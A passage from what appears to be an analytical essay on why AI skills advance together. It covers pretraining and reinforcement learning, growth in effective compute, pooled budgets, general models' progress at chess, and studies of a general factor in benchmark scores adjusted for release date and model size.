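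Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics when they compared saved copies of a single billion-parameter language model, trained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. But extra computation was sometimes better used for reinforcement learning than for more pretraining. In their 20-million-parameter chess model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total computation grew.

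Reinforcement learning also did more than strengthen the models' existing preferences. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led them to choose correct moves they had almost never chosen before, although it reinforced some wrong moves too. On easy puzzles, it mostly reinforced correct moves they already preferred.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested how much pretraining a model needs in a new domain. The researchers built arithmetic problems that could appear in different settings, such as a zoo or a school, and trained 100-million-parameter models on them. Pretraining included problems with up to 20 operations in the main setting, but only two-operation problems in a second, rare setting. The researchers varied how common these simple problems were, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning, half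 of it in the rare setting.

Reinforcement learning failed in the rare setting when that setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. The 1% figure should not be taken as a general rule, since most subjects make up far less of the web, and Gu and colleagues found that larger models can learn rarer material. But the experiment shows that a little pretraining coverage can make a skill trainable without making the model good at it.

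In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with up to ten operations. Reinforcement learning on problems within that range made its first attempts more reliable, but did not increase the share of problems it could solve at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations did enable it to solve more problems, including ones with 15 to 20 operations. Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on how much the model still has to learn after pretraining, which may be why researchers disagree about it.

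Variety in pretraining also helps. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model to use different strategies from its pretraining data for different problems. Choosing among these strategies sometimes contributed more than improving any of them.

The reply therefore allows for both causes. Pretraining made it possible for models to learn many skills with a fairly small amount of further training, and laboratories, which could fund work on many domains from one pooled budget, chose which skills to improve first. A chess engine's developers had no similar starting point, because nothing their program had learned would have helped it with law or algebra.

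### Before and after late 2024

Most of the broad gains came from larger and better pretraining, as with GPT-3 and GPT-4, until OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. Since then, deliberate training for particular domains has mattered more. The change is clearest in contest programming, where OpenAI's general models rose from near the bottom of the Codeforces rankings to near the top after much more reinforcement learning.

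In 2025, more pretraining also looked like a poor investment. *AI in 2025* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much training computation as the largest Llama 3 model, yet models with apparently smaller pretraining runs and better later training overtook it. The essay estimates that additional effort was about 30 times more efficient in post-training than in pretraining. It attributes this mostly to the expense of running very large models for customers on the available chips. Pretraining still worked, and cheaper or better hardware could make more of it worthwhile again.

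The same essay makes the strongest claim that laboratories trained for particular skills on purpose. It says that models in 2025 improved at some of the things developers had optimised them for, such as coding, image recognition and benchmarks, and "did not hugely improve on everything else". The author calls these subjective impressions, but some measurements support them. In a set of cognitive abilities, GPT-4 and o1 matched or beat their predecessors on every one, while o3 was worse than its predecessor on 11%. The general factor also weakened after 2024, as we would expect if laboratories were improving some skills much more than others.

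Targeted training might make AI extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or a training environment, yet leave it held back by a gap between these and real work. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, considered this possibility in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion recorded by Patel (2026). He thought it unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. The contest victories of July 2026 can't show whether he is right, since programming and mathematics were among the laboratories' main targets.

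Deliberate training has improved some skills faster than others. Laboratories have also trained models to use computers and other tools, but this skill has lagged well behind contest programming. An attempt at a long computer task takes more time than an attempt at a contest problem and is often harder to check, so the same amount of computation gives a model fewer useful rewards. How quickly a targeted skill improves seems to depend on how easily a laboratory can generate and check attempts at it, and on how much the model has already learned from pretraining.

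## What sets the speed in single-skill systems and in general models

General models crossed the human range quickly largely because the resources devoted to them grew quickly. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and one training run improves many skills. Most game-playing programs, by contrast, had to rely on small teams, gradual improvements in chips and occasional new algorithms.

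### Computation, algorithms, data and money

Chess engines improved through the same four inputs as language models, but more slowly and at different times. Deep Blue combined fast search with handwritten rules for judging positions. AlphaZero later replaced those rules with a neural network that learned by playing against itself. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) note in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* that traditional engines such as Stockfish then adopted neural networks too. Funding could speed up progress considerably. Go programs improved slowly for decades, until DeepMind assigned a well-funded team to the problem and beat the top-ranked player within a few years.

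Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives most of the relevant growth rates for general models. The last row of this table is a much rougher estimate from a separate Epoch AI essay.

| Input | Growth per year | Factors of ten per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train frontier language models | 5× | 0.70 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 0.54 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 |
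| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5× | 0.40 |
| Software efficiency (best guess) | 10× | 1.0 |

Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in chip performance per dollar gives about 5.2, close to the growth in training computation. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of that growth, and better chips account for the rest.

Software efficiency covers everything that lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* combines it with computation in a single quantity:

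$$\text{effective compute} = \text{efficiency gain} \times \text{training compute}.$$

If a new method reaches the old result with a third of the computation, a run that uses it counts as three times as large.

Estimates of the efficiency gain vary widely. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about three times a year from the falling prices of openly released models. The later Epoch AI essay's best estimate is ten times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, because it also tries to include improvements in post-training.

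*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher figure. That figure measures how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. Developers who are catching up can train on the leading models' output, so this rate is a poor guide to how fast the leaders advance.

Better data may account for most of these gains. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered and synthetic text, much of it aimed at tasks they want models to do well, and they spend billions of dollars on data. The essay gives an early example of how much a good source of data can save. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of its capabilities for 3% of the computation. (This leaves out the cost of training BERT.)

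### A simple model of crossing dates

An illustration shows why growth rates matter so much for whether progress looks simultaneous. Suppose a system reaches human level in skill $d$ when its effective compute reaches a threshold $C_d$. If effective compute starts at $C_0$ and grows by $g$ factors of ten a year, the number of years until the crossing is

$$t_d = \frac{\log_{10} C_d - \log_{10} C_0}{g}.$$

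Suppose two skills have thresholds of $10^{24}$ and $10^{26}$ operations, and a developer starts at $10^{23}$ in 2020. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, the developer crosses the thresholds in 2021 and 2023. If it grows tenfold every four years, the developer crosses them in 2024 and 2032. The gap between the thresholds is the same in both cases, but people would say that AI had mastered the skills at about the same time only in the first case.

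The same division gives the time AI takes to cross the human range of one skill. If matching the best human requires about 32 times as much effective compute as matching a beginner (1.5 factors of ten), AI crosses that range in 1.5 years at the faster rate and six years at the slower one.

| Growth in effective compute (factors of ten a year) | Gap between crossings, thresholds two factors apart | Time to cross a human range 1.5 factors wide |
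|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 years | 6 years |
| 1.0 | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.2 (5× computation, 3× software) | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 1.7 (5× computation, 10× software) | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |

The slow rate is roughly what a project with a constant budget might achieve. Better chips would add 0.17 factors of ten a year at the current pace, and modest software improvements could add the rest. The rate of 1.0 assumes fivefold annual growth in computation and software progress at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, so it is a cautious estimate for general models.

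On these numbers, skills whose thresholds differ by a factor of 100 would cross them within about two years of each other, even if the skills had no abilities in common. Crossing at close to the same time is therefore weak evidence that skills share abilities.

The calculation is more informative about long delays. At the last two rates in the table, a skill that lags by five years would need 6 to 8.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. Such a skill seems more likely to be limited by something else, such as a lack of suitable data or of a good enough robot hand.

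### Where the model fails

Nobody has measured the thresholds, and effective compute doesn't determine every skill equally. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares OpenAI's model with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 164 for Fable 5.1, and set a record in mathematics. But on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. If one quantity set the level of every skill, the model that led overall would also lead in software engineering.

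Developers also move the thresholds when they change the training data, because a model learns a domain sooner when more of the text is about it. If much of the software progress comes from better data for chosen tasks, $g$ differs between skills as well. It could be very high for contest mathematics and close to the growth in raw computation for a skill that nobody prepares data for.

The effects of computation and software are also hard to separate. The Epoch AI essay describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. A small project therefore gains less from the same invention than a large one, which would widen the gap between single-skill programs and general models. However, these experiments used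 at most $10^{18}$ operations, while the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$, according to Epoch AI.

Capability has not grown at a constant rate either. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. According to the essay, capabilities also improved over a recent year in which training computation grew little, and better data is the more likely explanation.

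Training computation may soon grow more slowly. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of its growth since 2018, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile and that developers will reach this limit around 2027. Leading laboratories have also expanded faster than the world's supply of chips because they use only part of it. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total chip production as their share rises. Annual capital spending on AI is already approaching a trillion dollars.

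If training computation grew only as fast as sales of new computing power, at 2.5 times a year, and software improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow by about 0.9 factors of ten a year. Thresholds two factors of ten apart would then be crossed 2.3 years apart, instead of 1.7. Progress would be slower but would still look fairly simultaneous.

### Pooled budgets

A company that builds only a Welsh translator can't sensibly spend more than Welsh translation will earn, while one that trains a general model can spend what lawyers, programmers and students will pay in total, and its Welsh-speaking customers benefit from the whole investment. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money goes on running models for customers,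 but no chess or translation program ever had a comparable budget.

Suppose 1,000 skills could each attract $10 million. A single general model that pooled this money would have $10 billion, 1,000 times the budget of a project for one skill. In the simple model, that budget gives a lead of three factors of ten, which a project growing by 0.25 factors of ten a year would need 12 years to make up.

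That is the most pooling could achieve. If the skills had nothing in common, the general model would have to divide its training among them, and each would again get about $10 million worth. Pooling gives the full advantage only if training on one skill also helps with the others, through shared abilities or at least a shared command of language. So the pooled-budget explanation partly depends on transfer between skills.

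Some savings from general training don't depend on transfer between skills. Developers need to design a training algorithm, write the software and build a data centre only once, whatever subjects the training data covers. These fixed costs matter most for skills with small markets. Few people would have paid for a system that answers exam questions in Welsh, but GPT-4 could answer them fairly well even though OpenAI built nothing for that purpose.

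A shared training run doesn't necessarily provide the expert examples, realistic environments and automatic checks that a particular skill may need. Laboratories have more reason to pay for these in programming than in subjects with few customers. Neglected skills could therefore improve quickly at first, as the general model improves, and then fall behind near the top of the human range.

### Chess by both routes

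Chess is a good test of these ideas because single-skill engines surpassed the best humans long before general models could play it. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini explained that until 2023, a machine-learning system played well only if people had designed it for games. They specified the board and how the pieces move, then trained the system by having it play against itself.

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model designed to write English rather than play games. Users found that when they gave it the written record of an unfinished chess game, it continued with good moves. Slatton (2023) estimated its rating at about 1800 after it beat a level of the chess engine Stockfish rated 1700 and lost respectably to another rated 2000. *Debunking the Chessboard* generated hundreds of games with several GPT models and put this one at about 1750. Both ratings are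 at the level of a strong club player.

However, OpenAI had trained at least one of its models on a lot of chess games. An appendix to OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) discloses that GPT-4's pretraining data included written records of games, all between players rated 1800 or higher. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) thought this explained why no other company's models had shown any skill at chess by late 2024. The appendix doesn't mention GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, but if OpenAI trained that model on the same collection, it played at about the level of the weakest players in the collection.

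Slatton had earlier tried the chat version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions and descriptions of the board, and it lost heavily to a chess engine that looked only one move ahead. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at most other things, so greater effective compute doesn't guarantee greater skill at every task. Slatton suspected that training the model to be a chat assistant had made it worse at chess. Willison describes later tests in which models played much better when given just three examples of valid moves, or when made to repeat the whole game before choosing a move. This suggests that the models had chess knowledge they didn't normally use.

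General models were still weak at chess in 2025. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best model tested against an engine, OpenAI's o3 at low reasoning effort, was rated about 758, only slightly above an average player. General models then improved quickly. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led a public chess competition between language models. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported a large improvement over the previous Gemini generation.

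Bhaskar and colleagues tested several models in October 2026 by having each play 32 games against chess engines. Their estimates use the scale of Lichess, a free chess website:

| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Median FIDE Master | 2470 |
| Median Grandmaster | 2730 |

At these ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 5% against the median grandmaster, counting a draw as half a win. The numbers depend heavily on the test. Another leaderboard, listed in Doroshenko's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), rated the preview version of the same model at 1869 in April. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or anything newer, so the best models may now be stronger.

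Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) measures progress on a single set of positions. The group generated 100 puzzles that appear in no other source, so models can't have memorised the answers. The top score was below 40% in December 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

Five people also tried 20 of the puzzles each. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, both got 75%, while the other three got between 40% and 50%. These figures are rough, since chance alone could easily change a score on 20 puzzles by ten points. The sampled puzzles were also slightly harder for models than the full set.

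General models went from beginner to strong amateur at chess in much less time than engines did, but in late 2026 those tested were still well inside the human range. They had already reached the top in programming and mathematics contests. We would expect chess to lag in this way if it benefits from a pooled budget without being a main target. However, Google runs chess competitions for its models and may also have trained them for the game, so the evidence is imperfect.

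### Whether learning from people imposes a ceiling

Chess suggests another explanation for a delay near the top. A model that learns to predict human moves gets the best training score by predicting the bad ones too. If a typical player would lose a knight in some position, an accurate model predicts the move that loses it. Pretraining on human text might therefore bring a model to human level quickly and then improve it little.

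Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, examined this argument mathematically. They consider $k$ experts who contribute equally to the data for every position. A perfect imitator that chooses moves as often as the experts do has an expected reward of

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i),$$

where $R(f_i)$ is the expected reward of expert $i$. An average can't exceed its largest member, so this imitator never beats the best expert.

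The result changes if the model favours the moves to which it assigns the highest probability. In language models, a setting called temperature controls this. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses moves with the probabilities it has learned, and as the temperature approaches zero, it almost always plays the most probable move.

Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position and the other 60% split evenly among six different mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5, under the usual formula, that rises to 73%, and near zero the model almost always plays the best move. Lowering the temperature is in effect like taking a vote among the players, which the best move wins because the mistakes are split among six moves.

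Zhang and colleagues tested this with models of 50 million parameters, trained on chess games from Lichess. The training data contained only written moves, with no board or rules. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, and another on games by players rated up to 1300. Both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. Most of the benefit of the low temperature came from much better moves in a small share of positions.

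A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outplay them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in its training data, since a vote helps only when people make different mistakes. If 60% of players make the same mistake, a low temperature makes the model repeat it every time. Alternatively, models this small may have been unable to play much above 1500, whatever games they were trained on.

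*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a model can surpass its sources besides removing their errors. In "skill selection", the model relies on the right expert for each question, and in "skill generalization", it goes beyond what any of the experts showed. These are likely to matter more for general models than for chess programs, because no one person is an expert in every field a general model covers, from law to organic chemistry to Icelandic.

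Some of the web text used for training records things other than human skill, such as weather measurements, server logs and DNA sequences. To predict these, a model has to learn about weather, computers or biology, and human ability doesn't limit how well it can do so. Pretraining therefore has no general ceiling at human level. Human performance may still limit skills that a model can learn only by watching people, because text contains few examples of the best performance and none of anything better. In chess, for example, the 1,899 grandmasters make up less than 0.01% of active online players.

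Systems can get past this limit by testing their own attempts. Shen and colleagues point out that AlphaGo began by imitating human games, while AlphaZero skipped this stage and became stronger. In their own chess experiments, reinforcement learning on puzzles made the larger models' first attempts much more reliable but hardly changed the number of puzzles they solved at least once in 16 attempts. More pretraining on human games sometimes raised that number more, so those games still strongly influenced what the models could find.

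Bhaskar and colleagues got a language model to play far better than its first teacher. They started with a general model of about 3 billion parameters and connected it to Leela, a chess network that plays at a nearly superhuman level without searching ahead. After training the combined system to read Leela's internal signals, they gave it explanations of chess positions written by GPT-5.6 Sol. It then improved by repeating a cycle:

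1. The system explains a position and suggests three promising moves.
2. It explains the position that each of those moves would produce.
3. Another language model combines the three explanations into a new explanation of the original position.
4. The researchers discard the new explanation if Stockfish finds that its moves are worse than the original ones.
5. They train the system on the explanations that remain.

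Over seven rounds, its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, more than 600 points above GPT-5.6 Sol and close to the median grandmaster's. It gained 757 points in the first four rounds but only 158 in the last three, and it got worse in one of those three. This may mean that progress slows near the top, though ratings based on 32 games are imprecise.

Much of this strength came from Leela. Without Leela, and before the repeated cycle began, the system had the same rating as a model that had lost all 32 games. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can rise above human-style explanations with the help of an expert network and a reliable check. It doesn't show that the model could have done so by reading alone.

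Contest programming gives better evidence about general models, which passed the best human contestants without stalling for long near the top of the human range. Reinforcement learning on problems that a computer could check helped them do so. Chess is at least as easy to check, so general models' slower progress at it looks more like a result of laboratories' priorities than of a limit on learning from text.

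A lasting delay is more likely where expert examples are rare and answers can't be checked quickly, as in choosing a promising research question. Pretraining could bring models to the level of competent researchers on such a task, but a larger training run on the same text might then add little. If so, the growth rates for effective compute would be a poor guide to when models surpass the best people.

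## Whether skills rise together beyond a shared trend in time

Rapid growth in effective compute can take many skills past human level at nearly the same time, even if the skills have nothing in common. A stricter test of shared abilities is to compare models of similar date and size. If the models that are unusually good at mathematics also tend to be good at law and programming, those skills probably share something beyond the general pace of progress. Researchers have looked for this pattern with methods that psychologists developed to study human intelligence, but few have controlled for date and size.

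### How to measure a general factor

People who score well on vocabulary tests also tend to score well on arithmetic tests. Psychologists describe this pattern with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the difference in people's scores across many tests. Researchers can apply the same idea to language models.

A common way to look for such a dimension is principal component analysis. It starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The scores are first rescaled so that every test has a variance of 1, which means that the models differ by the same typical amount on each. The first component is the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most from model to model. If the models that do well on one test do well on all of them, the weights are roughly equal and the first component is close to a model's average score. The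 second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

Researchers usually report the share of the total variance that the first component captures. If there are $K$ tests and every pair has the same positive correlation $r$, the total variance is $K$, the first component has a variance of $1+(K-1)r$, and its share is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}.$$

For five tests, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair gives a share of 60%. Five unrelated tests still give 20%, because each accounts for a fifth of the variance.

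Some studies instead use factor analysis, which is meant to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each. Their percentages may refer only to the shared part, so they are not directly comparable with those from principal component analysis.

### How a time trend can look like a general ability

Suppose that the score of model $i$ on test $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = t_i + e_{ij},$$

where $t_i$ depends only on the model's release date and $e_{ij}$ is independent noise. If the trend has a variance of 4 across the models and the noise has a variance of 1, any two tests have a correlation of $4/(4+1) = 0.8$. Five such tests produce a "general factor" with 84% of the variance.

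Nothing in this example connects the skills. Five separate teams could have worked on them, each improving its own part of the model at the same pace. Subtracting the trend would reduce the correlations to zero and the first component's share to 20%.

Differences in size can have the same effect, since models released in a single month may range from small, cheap ones to the largest available. However, both pretraining explanations predict that a larger model trained on the same text will be better at many skills, so controlling for size removes part of what they are meant to explain. It leaves the narrower question of whether, among models with equal resources, those that are better at one skill tend to be better at the others.

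### Correlations without adjustment

The early studies found very strong general factors. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) compared 591 models from a public leaderboard on twelve tests. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40–50% in people.

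Part of this difference probably comes from the choice of tests, since nine of the twelve came from a single exam, MMLU. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that a narrow set of tests could have inflated the factor. They expected four narrower groups of abilities beneath it but found only one, which combined reading with specialist knowledge.

The analysis did not adjust for date or model size, although the models ranged from about 100 million to more than 70 billion parameters. The general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters, so a linear relationship with size would account for about 29% of the variance in the factor.

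In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 models that had only been pretrained. The first principal component of the models' scores on eight benchmarks captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together captured about 97%. Within each family of similarly trained models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation.

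The second component mainly reflected mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming. Using these few components, Ruan and colleagues could predict how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require a series of actions from the results of weaker models. Programming ability mattered most for those predictions. This suggests that some untested skills depend on skills that benchmarks already measure, but the study did not adjust for date either.

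Correlations also remain high between different subjects. Epoch AI sorted 17 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and calculated rank correlations, which depend only on how each benchmark orders the models. The median correlation was only modestly higher for benchmarks in the same category (0.79) than for those in different categories (0.68). (Epoch AI's analysis notes swap these two figures, apparently by mistake.)

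Epoch AI warns that the range of release dates strongly affects these figures. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would score the later model higher. Some pairs of benchmarks share only five models, too few for a reliable correlation.

A separate analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found a weaker general factor in a more varied set of benchmarks, all created since 2023. The first component captured about half of the variance. The second was only borderline statistically significant, but models that scored high on it were good at working through tasks on a computer and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models from Anthropic, which has concentrated on programming and similar work.

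This analysis also did not adjust for date. Most models lacked a score on at least one test, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on the most similar models. These estimates could strengthen or weaken the apparent pattern.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a single general dimension and estimates where each model lies on it. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

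$$p_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can have very different slopes:

| Capability on the index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
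|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using models tested on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks to one another. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The calculation uses no release dates or amounts of computation, so it does not assume that models improve over time. But it also does not control for date. Later models score higher on most benchmarks, which helps a single number fit the data.

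The index gives each model only one number, so it cannot show that models have only one general ability. A better test is how well that number predicts individual scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested an earlier version on 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 scores covering about a fifth of the possible combinations. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the single number accounted for 71% of the variation on average.

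The prediction errors matched the laboratories' specialties. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI points out that a very specialised model can score low on the index even if it is excellent in its own field.

Epoch AI now measures such differences with separate indexes for particular domains. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these indexes keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then recalculate models' capabilities from the benchmarks in one domain. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's advantage in software engineering has lasted through most generations. Its disadvantage in mathematics may be shrinking, since Claude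 Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general scores there.

These specialties are small compared with the progress that all leading models share. At the index's recent pace, Claude Fable 5.1's three-point advantage in software engineering equaled less than three months of progress. However, every leading laboratory works hard on both programming and mathematics, so models may differ more in skills that only some laboratories have targeted.

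### Adjusting for size and date

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, removed the effect of model size from the scores of openly released models on 19 tasks, such as recalling details from a table and keeping track of shuffled objects. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve relating score to parameter count, then compared the parts of the scores the curve did not explain. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. By the formula above, this would reduce the first component's share from about 66% to 51%.

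Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies largely reflected model size. Size was probably only part of it, because in Kearns's own data it accounted for about 47% of the differences in the strongest factor, and three-quarters of the average correlation between tasks remained after adjusting for size. Some of what remained could still reflect unequal resources, since two models with the same number of parameters may have trained on very different amounts of text.

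Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adjusted for date instead. For 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variance. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share fell to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71.

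If the benchmarks had shared only a date trend, the share would have fallen to about 20%. A linear trend in time therefore explains only a small part of this general factor. But Krakauer did not control for size or spending. GPT-4 scored far higher than Llama 2 70B Chat on the tests combined despite coming out four months earlier, and adjusting for date cannot explain that gap.

Krakauer's most striking claim is that the general factor weakened as laboratories began to specialise. On four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, contest mathematics and programming, the results for models from each period were:

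| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first models trained to reason at length. It has only four models, too few to establish a change, and Krakauer calls the result for this period descriptive. The scores of four models have at most three principal components, so the first would capture at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

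The correlations could also have fallen without any specialisation. In the earlier example, the common trend had a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1. If the models became more alike in general ability, so that the common variance fell to 0.75, the correlation would be 0.43, the same as Krakauer's figure for the last period. By then, leading models were also close to the maximum score on some of the older benchmarks, so the differences between their scores on those benchmarks were mostly noise.

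The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more models, and Krakauer argues that neither period was long enough for a time trend to matter. However, the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one about six, so the earlier period would contain more shared improvement, which could explain some of the difference.

Krakauer also removed the first component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as evidence of trade-offs, such as models gaining knowledge by giving up some programming skill, but much of the negative correlation follows from the arithmetic. When the first component is close to the average of five tests, subtracting it leaves five numbers that add up to about zero for every model. If those numbers vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −0.25.

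The pattern among the remaining correlations is more informative than their average. Performance on contest mathematics correlated with performance on graduate-level science questions, and performance on school mathematics correlated with performance on short programming problems. This fits the idea that skills advance in groups, although the correlation between contest mathematics and science was much weaker in the models from mid-2024.

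In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a larger and more recent sample and fixed the hypotheses before the analysis. The data came from a leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 421 model configurations, 96 of which had scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one reasoning setting, so a model can appear more than once. Four of the benchmarks were meant to represent paid professional work or multi-step tool use.

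The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. After adjustment for release date, its share was 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for this change ran from a rise of about 5 points to a drop of about 33, so it is uncertain whether release date made any difference. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was larger, from 90.2% to about 66%.

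Zhu could adjust for training computation in only 58 models. In that group, adjusting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and computation lowered it by only 9.3 points. Zhu suggests that date and computation overlap because later models are also larger. The unexpectedly smaller drop also shows how unstable these shares are in small samples.

The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. A simple average of the other eleven benchmarks accounted for 77% of the differences between models on an economic benchmark, and a three-factor summary accounted for 81%. The improvement was similar for the eight non-economic benchmarks, so the extra factors were not specific to paid work. The three-factor summary lost its advantage when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

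The studies adjusted for different things:

| Study | Sample | Adjustment for date | Adjustment for size or computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | No | No |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 8 benchmarks | No | No, but compared computation within families |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | No | No |
| Kearns | Openly released models, 19 tasks | No | Yes, parameters |
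| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | Yes | No |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Yes | Only for 58 models |

A general factor seems to remain after adjusting for either date or size, but there is little evidence about whether it remains after adjusting for both. Models from the best-funded laboratories may also be trained on better data for every subject, and neither adjustment fully accounts for that.

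### What could cause the remaining correlation

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on many tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI counts Claude's distinctive strengths as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's success in programming did not automatically make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

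A third possibility lies between these two. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that test scores can correlate without any single general ability if each test draws on many small components and shares some of them with other tests. Krakauer discusses this as one reading of the general factor in language models. Thomson's explanation fits the experiments in which training on one subject helped with others that use similar procedures, and it would allow some pairs of skills to share many more components than others.

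Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that their developers could not have prepared for, then checking whether the scores follow the general factor. This is hard because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Researchers also tend to notice new benchmarks when leading models do badly on them, which would make unusual skills look less connected to general ability than they are.

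### Time horizons in different domains

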